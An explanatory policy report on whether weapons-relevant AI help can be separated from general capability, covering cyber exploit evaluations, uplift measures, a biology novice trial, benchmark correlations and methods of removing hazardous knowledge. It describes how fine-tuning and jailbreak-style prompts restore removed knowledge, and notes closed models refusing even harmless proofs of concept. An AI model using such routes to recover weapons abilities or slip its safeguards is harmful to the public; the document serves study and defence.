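# Separating general-purpose AI capability from weapons-relevant uplift in release and export controls

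## What does it mean to separate general capability from weapons help?

Developers train general-purpose AI models for many tasks, including writing, programming and scientific reasoning. Some of those abilities also help people break into computer networks or build biological or chemical weapons. In response, developers have made their models refuse certain requests and have reserved some abilities for vetted customers. Legislatures have written rules on the release of powerful models, and in June 2026 the US government put two Anthropic models under export control. Such measures can restrict a whole model or try to restrict only its help with weapons, which assumes that somebody can distinguish that help from everything else the model does.

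### One skill, four requests

The easiest example comes from computer security. A programmer at a firm that makes hospital booking software might give a model the firm's code and ask whether it is well written. She then asks whether the code contains a flaw that an outsider could abuse. The model finds one, and she asks for a demonstration that an outsider could exploit it. Her fourth request is for the model to use that flaw to break into one named hospital's booking system and copy the patient records.

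All four requests require the model to read code and work out how the program will behave, including on input that its author did not expect. The later requests demand more of the same skill. They differ in purpose (from repair to theft), target (from the firm's own files to a live system that belongs to somebody else) and detail (from a general remark to a working tool). The model may have very little information about the purpose. The request "find vulnerabilities in my code", an example from OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), could come from someone about to patch the code or from someone about to attack it.

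Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Mythos Preview support the view that fixing software flaws and exploiting them draw on a shared skill. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company did not explicitly train the model to write exploits, which are programs that turn a flaw into a break-in. The paper attributes this ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomous work, which also made the model better at patching. This is the developer's own explanation. However, a model can be good at finding and fixing flaws yet nearly useless at exploiting them. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was good at the first two tasks but produced a working exploit for flaws in the Firefox browser only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181.

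The fourth request is also no longer hypothetical, at least in a laboratory. When AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gave Mythos Preview network access and directed it to attack, it carried out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable test networks.

### Why "dual-use" does not settle the matter

An *enabling capability* is a general skill, such as finding software flaws or planning laboratory experiments, that is useful for lawful work but could also contribute to a weapon. *Specific weapons assistance* is information or action that directly advances a particular weapon or attack. The programmer's first request draws on an enabling capability, and her last asks for specific weapons assistance. People disagree about the two requests in between.

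Something with both lawful and harmful uses is usually called "dual-use", but the term fits nearly everything in the sequence. Anthropic, in a public account of the safeguards on its model Claude Fable 5, calls all security capabilities dual-use and so has to sort them by other criteria. It classes ordinary secure coding as benign. It treats finding flaws as low-risk if other widely available models can already find them, and as high-risk if they cannot. Writing exploits is also high-risk. Malware is prohibited, although Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly use some of the techniques in that class. On this account, whether a high-risk activity is legitimate depends on who does it and under what authority. The hospital might have hired the programmer to test its defences by breaking in, and no one could tell that from the code.

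One could instead ask how much work remains between a model's answer and the harm. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea in a test of 430 tasks, each with a piece of vulnerable software. For each flaw, models were asked for an analysis, a proof of concept (a minimal demonstration that the flaw exists) and an exploit. One case is a flaw in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. The analysis describes the mistake, a proof of concept crashes PHP, and a public exploit lets an outsider run commands on the server remotely.

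The middle stage, producing a proof of concept, can involve either safe or risky help. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that a proof of concept shows only that someone can reach or reproduce a bug. An attacker may still be unable to do any damage with it. But for some flaws, even the smallest demonstration is most of an attack. Saebo and colleagues therefore had three security experts grade every proof of concept from 1, where it only reaches the flaw, to 4, where it achieves the break-in or would after trivial changes. Saebo's team drew the main line separating safe from risky help between grades 2 and 3.

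Pairs of experts who graded the same item using written instructions gave it the same grade in 52.5 per cent of comparisons and agreed on which side of the line it belonged in 82.4 per cent. The models drew the line more crudely, and five of the seven closed models tested refused everything beyond analysis, including all 157 proofs of concept graded 1 or 2.

### Uplift, and the question of "compared with what?"

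Whether an answer counts as help depends partly on what the person could have done without it. *Uplift* is the name for that difference. In its simplest form it is a subtraction:

$$\text{uplift} = P(\text{success} \mid \text{model and other tools}) - P(\text{success} \mid \text{other tools alone})$$

The table below uses invented figures for three kinds of attacker attempting the same break-in. One baseline is a search engine and ordinary security software, and the other adds an older AI model that anyone can download. To keep the sums simple, the older model gives no extra help to an attacker who has the new one.

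| Attacker (all figures invented) | Chance with ordinary tools | Chance with ordinary tools and older model | Chance with new model added | Uplift over ordinary tools | Uplift over ordinary tools and older model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 2% | 9% | 12% | 10 points | 3 points |
| Trained practitioner | 20% | 42% | 50% | 30 points | 8 points |
| Expert team | 88% | 90% | 92% | 4 points | 2 points |

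The new model gives everyone the same answers, but its uplift ranges from 2 to 30 points. In this made-up example, the practitioner gains most because she knows enough to use the answers but not enough to do well without them.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) divides the two probabilities instead of subtracting them. With ordinary tools as the baseline, this moves the novice to the top with a sixfold increase, while the practitioner's chance grows only two and a half times. A ratio can look alarming when the starting chance is tiny, though subtracting can hide a large proportional change. A full estimate of risk would also need to include how much damage a successful attack does and how many more people attempt one because the model exists, which neither measure counts.

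An experiment by Saebo and colleagues shows the effect of the baseline with real figures, although the attackers were AI models. They had two downloadable models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and MiMo V2.6 Pro, write exploits, once with a working proof of concept and once without. With a grade 4 proof of concept, DeepSeek's successes rose from 15 to 26 out of 27 tasks, and MiMo's from 21 to 26. With a grade 3 proof of concept, DeepSeek's rose from 14 to 17 out of 24, and MiMo's from 11 to 18. In both cases, the model that did worse unaided gained more, though the sizes of the gains are rough because there were so few tasks.

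Anyone who reports an uplift figure therefore has to state whom it applies to and what baseline it is measured against. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends replacing the phrase "human uplift study" with a description that names the system, outcome, population and comparison, partly because some researchers use "uplift" for any gain in human performance, harmful or not. Developers' thresholds specify some of this. One framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) looks for "material uplift" beyond public research or tools. Its threshold refers to a non-expert for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and to a moderately skilled actor for cyberattacks.

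Measured uplift also depends on the date of the baseline. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), as quoted in the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, measured biological and chemical help to novices against the tools available in 2021. That baseline doesn't change when competitors release similar models. Anthropic's draft scale for rating ways around Fable 5's safeguards instead compares a model with the tools available at the time of the rating. In its example, a user tricks a model into finding Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. The rating at that time is serious, assuming no other tool could find the flaw. Today the same model behavior provides zero uplift because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

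A moving baseline lets risk rise gradually. In the table, the new model adds only 3 percentage points to the novice's chance once the older one is available. A regulator might well accept that increase, yet together the two models have raised the novice's chance from 2 per cent to 12. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns of this accumulation of small increases. A frozen baseline errs the other way, because it attributes to a new model help that people can already get elsewhere.

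For open models, the comparison with existing tools goes back to *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), which built on a policy brief described in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024). The paper defines *marginal risk* as the extra risk to society from deliberate misuse, beyond what closed models or older technology such as web search already pose. For example, a language model that gives accurate information about a dangerous pathogen may add little risk if the same information is on the internet.

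Their framework has six steps, and it asks for more than the subtraction does:

1. Name the threat, the likely attackers and their resources.
2. Establish how much risk exists without open models.
3. Establish what defences exist without them.
4. Present evidence of the additional risk.
5. Ask how easily society could defend against that addition.
6. State the assumptions and the uncertainty.

Steps 3 and 5 can each change the answer. If email filters stop a machine-written scam as reliably as a human-written one, a model that writes better scams may add little harm. Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. They also judged the marginal risk from open models in automated flaw-finding to be low, but they were assessing the models of February 2024, two years before Mythos Preview. They stated that the framework cannot be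 used to decide whether to release a model, because it does not weigh the benefits of openness or account for unforeseen dangers.

### Weights, hosting and two meanings of "release"

*Model weights* are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The developer of an *open-weight model* lets anyone download its weights. A *hosted model* stays on its provider's servers, and customers use it over the internet, often through an API (an interface that lets their software send requests to the model).

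The provider of a hosted model can inspect requests, block answers and close accounts. The developer of an open-weight model gives up most of that control. Kapoor and colleagues explain that, by default, the developer does not see what people do with the model and cannot recall copies. Users can also remove its safeguards by *fine-tuning*, further training that changes how a finished model behaves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones on prominent tests, so the baseline, the "other tools" in the uplift formula, can improve a good deal within months.

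In the AI industry, to *release* a model means to make it available as a download or a hosted service. Export lawyers use the word differently. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exports with both civil and military uses. Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, a release happens when a foreign person's inspection of an item reveals technology or source code subject to the EAR, or when somebody exchanges such technology or source code with a foreign person in speech or writing.

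This can happen without anything crossing a border. SLAC's *Deemed Export*, a compliance page from a US national laboratory, explains that sharing export-controlled technology or source code with a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country of citizenship, called a *deemed export*. An engineer in the United States who shows controlled source code to a foreign colleague has therefore released it in the legal sense, even if the company never launches a product. In the industry's sense, a company releases a model when it opens a chatbot to the public, though it may not have shown any users the source code.

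### Five places to attach a control

A law or a company policy can take hold of a model at five points:

- A control on the whole model forbids its supply to anyone outside a permitted group, whatever they want it for.
- A control on answers forbids the provider to deliver certain kinds of help, whoever asks.
- A control on users forbids the provider to give certain abilities to people it has not vetted.
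- A control on end use forbids supplying or using the model for a stated purpose, such as developing a weapon, and leaves other purposes free.
- A control on the inputs to training forbids the supply or use of particular ingredients, such as hazardous data or advanced chips, so that the ability does not develop in the first place.

If the programmer is outside the permitted group, a control on the whole model blocks all four of her requests, including the quality review as well as the break-in. A control on answers can allow the review and block the break-in, but decisions about the two requests in between have to be based largely on what she types.

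A control on users grants access based on facts about the user. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, anyone may have code reviewed, vetted defenders may validate flaws, and approved organisations may also write exploits and test systems they have permission to attack. The program also controls answers, since it bars every customer from extortion and some other activities. OpenAI makes a similar division. It offers GPT-5.5 with trusted access for reviewing code and checking patches, and a separate model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for more specialised work such as authorised penetration testing.

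A control on end use would let the programmer have the model but forbid the theft, so it depends heavily on what the supplier knows, or could find out, about her plans. A control on inputs applies before she asks for anything. To block the break-in without also blocking the code review she asked for first, it would have to restrict an input that is needed for the break-in but not for the code review.

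## How much weapons uplift comes from general ability?

Many people in the field think a model's harmful abilities are a by-product of its general ability. On this view, a model that improves at programming, science and long tasks also improves at attacks, even if nobody teaches it to attack. If they are right, a developer can't avoid the dangerous abilities by leaving something out of training.

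The claim that general ability produces weapons uplift holds up best for cyberattacks, which consist almost entirely of work that a computer can do. Other weapons also require materials, equipment and hands-on skill, so a very capable model can still give a person little uplift.

### Cyberattacks

Carlini and colleagues attribute Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits to general gains in code, reasoning and autonomy. They compared it with earlier models on about a thousand open-source projects, grading each crash a model caused from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (complete control of the program). With one run on each of roughly 7,000 entry points, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each reached level 3 only once. Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten fully patched targets.

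Anthropic says that it did not *explicitly* train for this, but the training may still have included material about attacks. Public code comes with bug reports, patches and discussions of flaws, and a model can learn from all of them. To find out whether exploit writing depends on that material, someone would have to train a matching model without it and compare the two. OpenAI has also seen coding and cyber ability rise together. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports significant advances in both in Astra, which was then unreleased. When the model launched as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) called it the company's first to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability.

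The best outside evidence comes from a simulated company network that AISI calls "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. A second simulation, "Cooling Tower", represents an industrial control system. The table combines results from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

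| Model | Complete runs of "The Last Ones" | Complete runs of "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | none |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Ten runs is a small sample, and the counts vary slightly between reports. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gave AISI's initial figure for GPT-5.5 as 2 of 10. The gap between models is smaller in average steps than in complete runs, with Opus 4.6 averaging 16 steps and the first version of Mythos Preview averaging 22.

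Reliability, a general ability, helps a model complete long attacks. If a model gets each of the 32 steps right 95 per cent of the time, and the steps are independent, its chance of finishing is $0.95^{32}$, or about 19 per cent. At 98 per cent per step, the chance is about 52 per cent. Real steps are not independent, and a model can retry the ones it fails, but the calculation shows how a small gain in reliability could let a model complete many more attacks without learning any new technique.

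AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on short tasks that each test a particular cyber skill. On the 32-step network, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with the older Opus 4.5. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the cyber skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long task.

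Cyber ability and general software ability have also grown at similar rates, which suggests they may have the same source, though they could be growing at the same pace for separate reasons. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models can complete 80 per cent of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, with length measured by the time an expert would need. Data from METR, a research non-profit, imply a doubling every 4.2 months for software work in general.

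Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded AISI's cyber trend by a wide margin. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI, has testified that today's cyber capabilities follow a longstanding trend and are not an unexpected jump. That testimony is hard to reconcile with AISI's measurements. It also fits poorly with the assessment of Epoch AI, a research organisation that combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and called Mythos Preview a major advance in exploit development. A jump like this could come from general reliability passing the point at which long attacks start to succeed, as in the calculation above. It could also come from something in the training that helped cyber work in particular, and the published scores are consistent with either explanation.

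General progress does not improve every attacking skill equally. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a sharp overall increase in cyber capability, but Astra scored 52 per cent on evasion, against 51 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra consistently found and exploited serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. AISI's networks were easier targets, with no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and network access already gained at the start of each attack.

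All these tests measure a model's abilities rather than uplift, which concerns what a person can do with the model. In cyber the two are nearly the same, because the model can do the work itself. Carlini and colleagues mention that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to look for serious flaws overnight and had a working exploit the next morning. Without a comparison group, we can't calculate uplift from this example, but it is hard to believe that these engineers would have produced an exploit overnight with a search engine.

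### Biology

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model's advice helps beginners with hands-on laboratory work. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI tools and 77 to use the internet and the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

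For eight weeks the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together model producing a virus from its known genetic sequence. They received goals but no protocols, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks. Four people with models did (5.2 per cent), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting a beginner's chance of success by about three quarters and with models more than doubling it.

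The interval is so wide because hardly any participants finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them. At the rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial found no significant difference between the groups, but this is weak evidence that models made no difference.

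Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI multiplies a beginner's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate deserves less weight than a planned result because they turned to it only after low completion rates had weakened the planned analyses. Partial progress also favoured the group with AI access, which was ahead at 21 of 22 monitored steps and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

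The participants' difficulties offer some evidence about where biological help comes from. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but on a task that involved assembling DNA, they often produced wrong sequences and recommended wrong reagents. Participants who used the models more did no better at cell culture, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos show the hand movements.

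Hong and colleagues add that newer systems built for biology, such as Biomni Lab, make significantly fewer errors in sequence analysis because they are specially trained on genetic data and protocols. If this is right, some of the help that these beginners lacked comes from specialised data rather than general skill, and a control on training inputs could target that data, though it is also useful to ordinary biologists.

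A trial of novices cannot show what experts would gain. An expert can recognise a wrong sequence, ask better follow-up questions and carry out the procedure once she has the right answer, so she may need only a few minutes to recover from a mistake that would delay a beginner by a week. Experts also have little to gain on tasks they can already do, so any large uplift for them would have to appear in problems that stop experts, and the trial contained none. The trial also did not measure a whole project, because Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials and split the work into separate tasks. They warn against treating their figures as a worst case, and the models they used are now more than a year old.

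*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's assessment of its own model, draws on a newer study with human participants and on tests of knowledge, autonomous work and refusals. It concludes that Beam's contribution to biological-weapons capability is immaterial compared with what open-weight models already provide. That conclusion would hold even if Beam and the open-weight models could all give a novice substantial help.

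### Chemical and nuclear weapons

The evidence for chemistry comes from question tests, usually the 408 multiple-choice chemistry questions in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which also tests hazardous knowledge in biology and computer security. The *Beam Model Technical Report* cautions that scores on the chemistry questions do not directly establish any difference in what a model could contribute to actual misuse. An attacker would still have to obtain the starting materials, several of which the Chemical Weapons Convention controls, and then make and handle something very dangerous. This suggests that chemistry is closer to biology than to cyber, but a question test cannot confirm it.

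Nuclear weapons depend least on information. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Enriching uranium takes an industrial enrichment plant, and producing plutonium takes a reactor and a separation plant. These facilities are expensive and need specialised equipment, and inspectors and intelligence agencies look for them. Much of the underlying physics has been public for decades. In the Nth Country Experiment of 1964 to 1967, the American weapons laboratory at Livermore asked a few young physicists without access to secret designs to design a bomb from public literature, and they produced a credible one.

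The uplift formula shows what such a bottleneck does. An actor's chance of success is roughly a product:

$$P(\text{weapon}) = P(\text{material}) \times P(\text{working device} \mid \text{material})$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that a group has a 1 per cent chance of getting the material, and that a model raises the group's chance of then building a working device from 40 to 80 per cent. The overall chance doubles from 0.4 to 0.8 per cent, a gain of less than half a percentage point. For a state that already has the material, the same improvement would add 40 percentage points, although such a state probably employs physicists who need the model less.

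Controls on nuclear material and specialised equipment therefore remain largely effective whatever information a model can provide. Weapon-design answers are the easiest help to withhold, because they are specific and hardly anyone has a lawful need for them. Help with building the plant would be harder to single out, because a state that wanted to enrich uranium could ask a model about metallurgy, machine control or project planning, as could any civilian manufacturer. The help that could ease the bottleneck is mostly general engineering of this kind.

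### Do dangerous scores follow general scores?

A more direct test of the by-product claim is whether models with higher general scores also do better on weapons tests. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked this for 26 chat models. They used principal component analysis to combine each model's scores on a dozen tests of reasoning, knowledge and mathematics into a general score, which was the weighted sum that differed most between models. This sum captured 70.8 per cent of the variation in the test scores. They then checked how closely the ranking by general score matched the ranking on WMDP.

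More capable models knew more hazardous material, and the match was close. The paper counts a low score on WMDP as the safe result, so its correlations are negative: −87.5 per cent for biology, −81.1 for chemistry and −86.0 for computer security, where −100 would mean exactly opposite rankings. The general tests correlated with one another at only 67.5 per cent on average, but the general score combines a dozen tests, so it contains less noise than a single test and tends to correlate better with anything. Training compute predicted hazardous knowledge about as well as the general score did, at 91.1 per cent for biology.

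Those models are now old, and the newer analyses support the finding only indirectly because they mostly concern ordinary benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers 156 models and finds that one general factor accounts for 75 per cent of the variation across ten benchmarks. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. The correlation was nearly as high for pairs from different subjects (0.68) as for pairs from the same subject (0.79). Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also finds one dominant dimension, plus a secondary one nicknamed after Anthropic's Claude models.

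*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found that one factor explained 90 per cent of the variation among 19 models on five tests, but that a programming test and a test of difficult general knowledge had a correlation of only 0.04. Some correlations in that analysis may rest on as few as five models, so the 0.04 figure could easily change with more data. Cyberattacks draw more on programming and biological weapons more on scientific knowledge, so if the low correlation holds up, a model could improve at helping with one while barely improving at helping with the other.

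### Why a correlation does not settle it

Suppose that a model's weapons score $W$ is the sum of its general ability $G$ and a part $S$ that is specific to weapons:

$$W = G + S$$

Let $S$ vary from model to model independently of $G$, with a standard deviation of 5 points. In a sample that mixes small old models with large new ones, $G$ might have a standard deviation of 10. The correlation between $W$ and $G$ is then $10/\sqrt{10^2+5^2}$, or 0.89, which is about what Ren and colleagues found. Among models of a single generation, $G$ might have a standard deviation of only 3. The correlation then falls to $3/\sqrt{3^2+5^2}$, or 0.51, even though the weapons-specific part is just as large. Epoch AI warns of the same effect in real data, where benchmarks that cover a wide span of time show higher correlations because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

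Even a perfect correlation would only describe models as developers have usually built them. Engine power predicts top speed very well among cars without speed limiters, but a limiter lowers a car's top speed without changing its acceleration. Similarly, if no developer has tried to change $S$, it may hardly vary between models. The correlation would then be close to 1 even if $S$ were easy to change.

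Tests of weapons-relevant knowledge also partly measure general knowledge. Some of WMDP's chemistry questions cover general chemistry, so a model that knows the subject gets part of its "weapons" score from that knowledge. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, reports that models can pass some tests based on genetic sequences by using simple statistical patterns, in which case a high score may overstate their biological ability.

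A sample of general-purpose models also can't show whether systems without general ability can be dangerous. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that small, specialised systems trained on selected data might be, so it recommends that regulators test systems of any size on specific weapons tasks. If such dangerous systems exist, a rule that screens for general ability would miss them.

The correlation is still useful for forecasting. Without a deliberate change in training, a more capable general model will probably contain more hazardous knowledge than the last one. To find out whether general ability and hazardous knowledge can be separated, researchers have to change one model and measure both scores before and after. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a knowledge-removal method that lowered WMDP scores while largely preserving general ability, though it warns that a lower score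 does not prove that the hazardous ability is gone.

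## Can weapons knowledge be removed from a model?

Researchers have tried to remove hazardous knowledge at three stages. They can filter it out of the text before training. They can confine it during training to a few parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) and then delete those parameters. Or they can train a finished model to lose it, which is called *unlearning*. Filtering and confinement have worked well in fairly small models, mostly on biology. Unlearning has mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removed it, and a little further training brings it back. Even filtered knowledge can return, in two cases for less than $100 of computing, so these methods protect a hosted model better than one that anyone can download and retrain.

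### Filtering the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. The models shared a design and differed in what the team had filtered out of their training data. The filter worked in stages:

1. A language model listed key terms from 24,453 documents on biology related to biological weapons.
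2. A program searched every training document for those terms. About 91 per cent contained few or none and went straight into the training data.
3. In the strong version, the team discarded all the rest. In the weak version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the final phase of training, and the team discarded only those it judged hazardous.

The strong filter removed 8.42 per cent of the documents from the main phase of training and 9.36 per cent from the final phase. The weak filter removed 4.96 per cent from the final phase. Running the classifier took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training.

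O'Brien's team tested what the models still knew with the biology questions from WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge that Ren and colleagues compared with general scores. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46 per cent on this test, against 25 per cent for guessing, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, where the models had to rate each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. The team saw no decline on general tests, which covered reading, common sense and 53 academic subjects outside the most relevant parts of biology.

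O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning. Earlier safeguards typically failed within a few hundred steps (small updates to the model's weights). The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text related to biological threats. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid an alternative safeguard that the team had added after training.

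Ten thousand steps is less protection than it sounds. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that an attacker who already had suitable text could reverse this filter for less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could cheaply run thousands more. They expect suitable text to be harder to get than computing, and point out that the WMDP questions and datasets cost more than $200,000 to make. That sum paid for a research benchmark with expert-written questions, so it is only a rough guide to an attacker's costs.

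The filter also cannot stop a model from using information that somebody gives it. O'Brien's team wrote 1,000 questions and asked each one twice, once alone and once with a passage that contained the answer. The filtered models did well when given the passage. The team adds that a person who can find such a passage could read it without the model, so the uplift may be small. This is fair for the test questions, which the team designed to be trivial for a non-expert holding the passage. But the model might explain a difficult virology paper to a beginner who could not have understood it alone.

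Circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text, stopped models from using passages supplied to them. Combining it with filtering gave the best overall protection in the study, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

A filter that discards whole documents loses a lot of harmless text. A long article on the history of medicine might go because of two sentences. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. To measure the effect, they asked how much computing an ordinary model would need to predict medical text as well as the filtered one:

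$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{\text{computing used to train the filtered model}}{\text{computing an unfiltered model needs to match it on medical text}}$$

For the largest model, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token filtering. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss on other subjects.

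The slowdown grew with model size, which is encouraging because leading commercial models are far larger than those in these experiments. But filtering could also work less well on larger models, because they learn more from each example and so could learn more from the few hazardous passages that a filter misses. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this question as unresolved, and mentions an implementation of filtering that proved ineffective on gpt-oss, the open-weight models that OpenAI fine-tuned to see how dangerous they could become. Several large developers say they filter their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none had explained precisely what they removed or how they had checked the result.

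### Unlearning after training

Filtering requires a developer to decide what to remove before an expensive training run. Unlearning would let it remove knowledge after the model has been trained. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced its test partly to measure whether unlearning works, along with a method called RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning).

An unlearning method typically needs two collections of text, one to forget and one to retain. The simplest version trains the model to get worse at predicting the first while staying good at the second. If *loss* is a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, training tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

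$$L = L_{\text{retain}} - \lambda L_{\text{forget}}$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the weight given to forgetting. If it is too high, the model can also lose general ability, a risk that *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of unlearning methods, describes as catastrophic. RMU instead disrupts the model's internal signals when it processes hazardous text.

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) presents a way to tell whether a model that fails the WMDP benchmark after unlearning has lost the knowledge or only stopped using it. Suppose a model has unlearned the capitals of the world, and an attacker retrains it on half of them. Learning that Paris is the capital of France gives no clue to the capital of Peru, so if the model can now name the other half too, it must have kept that knowledge through the unlearning. In tests of this kind on facts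 learned in the original training, models recovered 88 per cent of the accuracy they had before unlearning.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports that fine-tuning a model on as few as 10 examples unrelated to the hazardous knowledge restored most of the hazardous abilities that RMU had suppressed. An owner who fine-tunes such a model to answer customer emails could therefore undo the safeguard by accident.

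Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reported a method that withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues chose not to use it as a comparison because two later studies had found that it resisted fine-tuning attacks poorly and damaged the model's other abilities. In May 2026, *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* still described quick recovery of the removed knowledge as a critical weakness of current methods. Unlearning can still make the knowledge harder for users of a hosted model to extract, but the survey lists jailbreak-style prompts among the ways to recover supposedly forgotten information.

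### Confining knowledge and deleting it

The third approach is to let some hazardous text reach the model but confine the resulting knowledge to parameters that can be deleted. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced the idea and tested it on a model with 0.7 billion parameters, using 20 virology-related words and word fragments to identify what to confine. After the researchers deleted the chosen parameters and retrained the model on some virology text, its loss was still up by 0.182 on hazardous biology text, compared with 0.032 on general text.

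Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, a project of Anthropic's fellowship programme, developed this into *selective gradient masking*. A gradient is the set of corrections that a training example suggests for the model's parameters. The method works as follows:

1. Reserve a small group of parameters for the hazardous subject.
2. When an example carries the label "hazardous", apply its corrections only to the reserved group.
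3. When an example carries the label "harmless", switch the reserved group off, so that the rest of the model learns to work without it.
4. Train as usual on examples with no clear label.
5. After training, set the reserved parameters to zero.

The team tested this on a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. At any given level of performance on general knowledge, the model with its reserved group deleted performed worse on biology than models trained on filtered text. This held for both a weak filter that dropped only biology articles and a strict one that also dropped medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment articles. Confinement made training on general knowledge 5 to 6 per cent less efficient.

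The team then fine-tuned each model on biology until it did as well as a model that had never lost the subject.

| Method | Steps until biology returned | Biology text used |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning (RMU) | 50 | 13 million tokens |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million tokens |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million tokens |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million tokens |

Confinement is as hard to undo as strict filtering, and one of its advantages is that it tolerates labelling mistakes, which are common. Shilov and colleagues cite a setting at which O'Brien's hazardous-biology filter caught 98 per cent of hazardous documents, but only 44 per cent of the documents it discarded were hazardous. Loosening such a filter to save harmless text also lets more hazardous text through.

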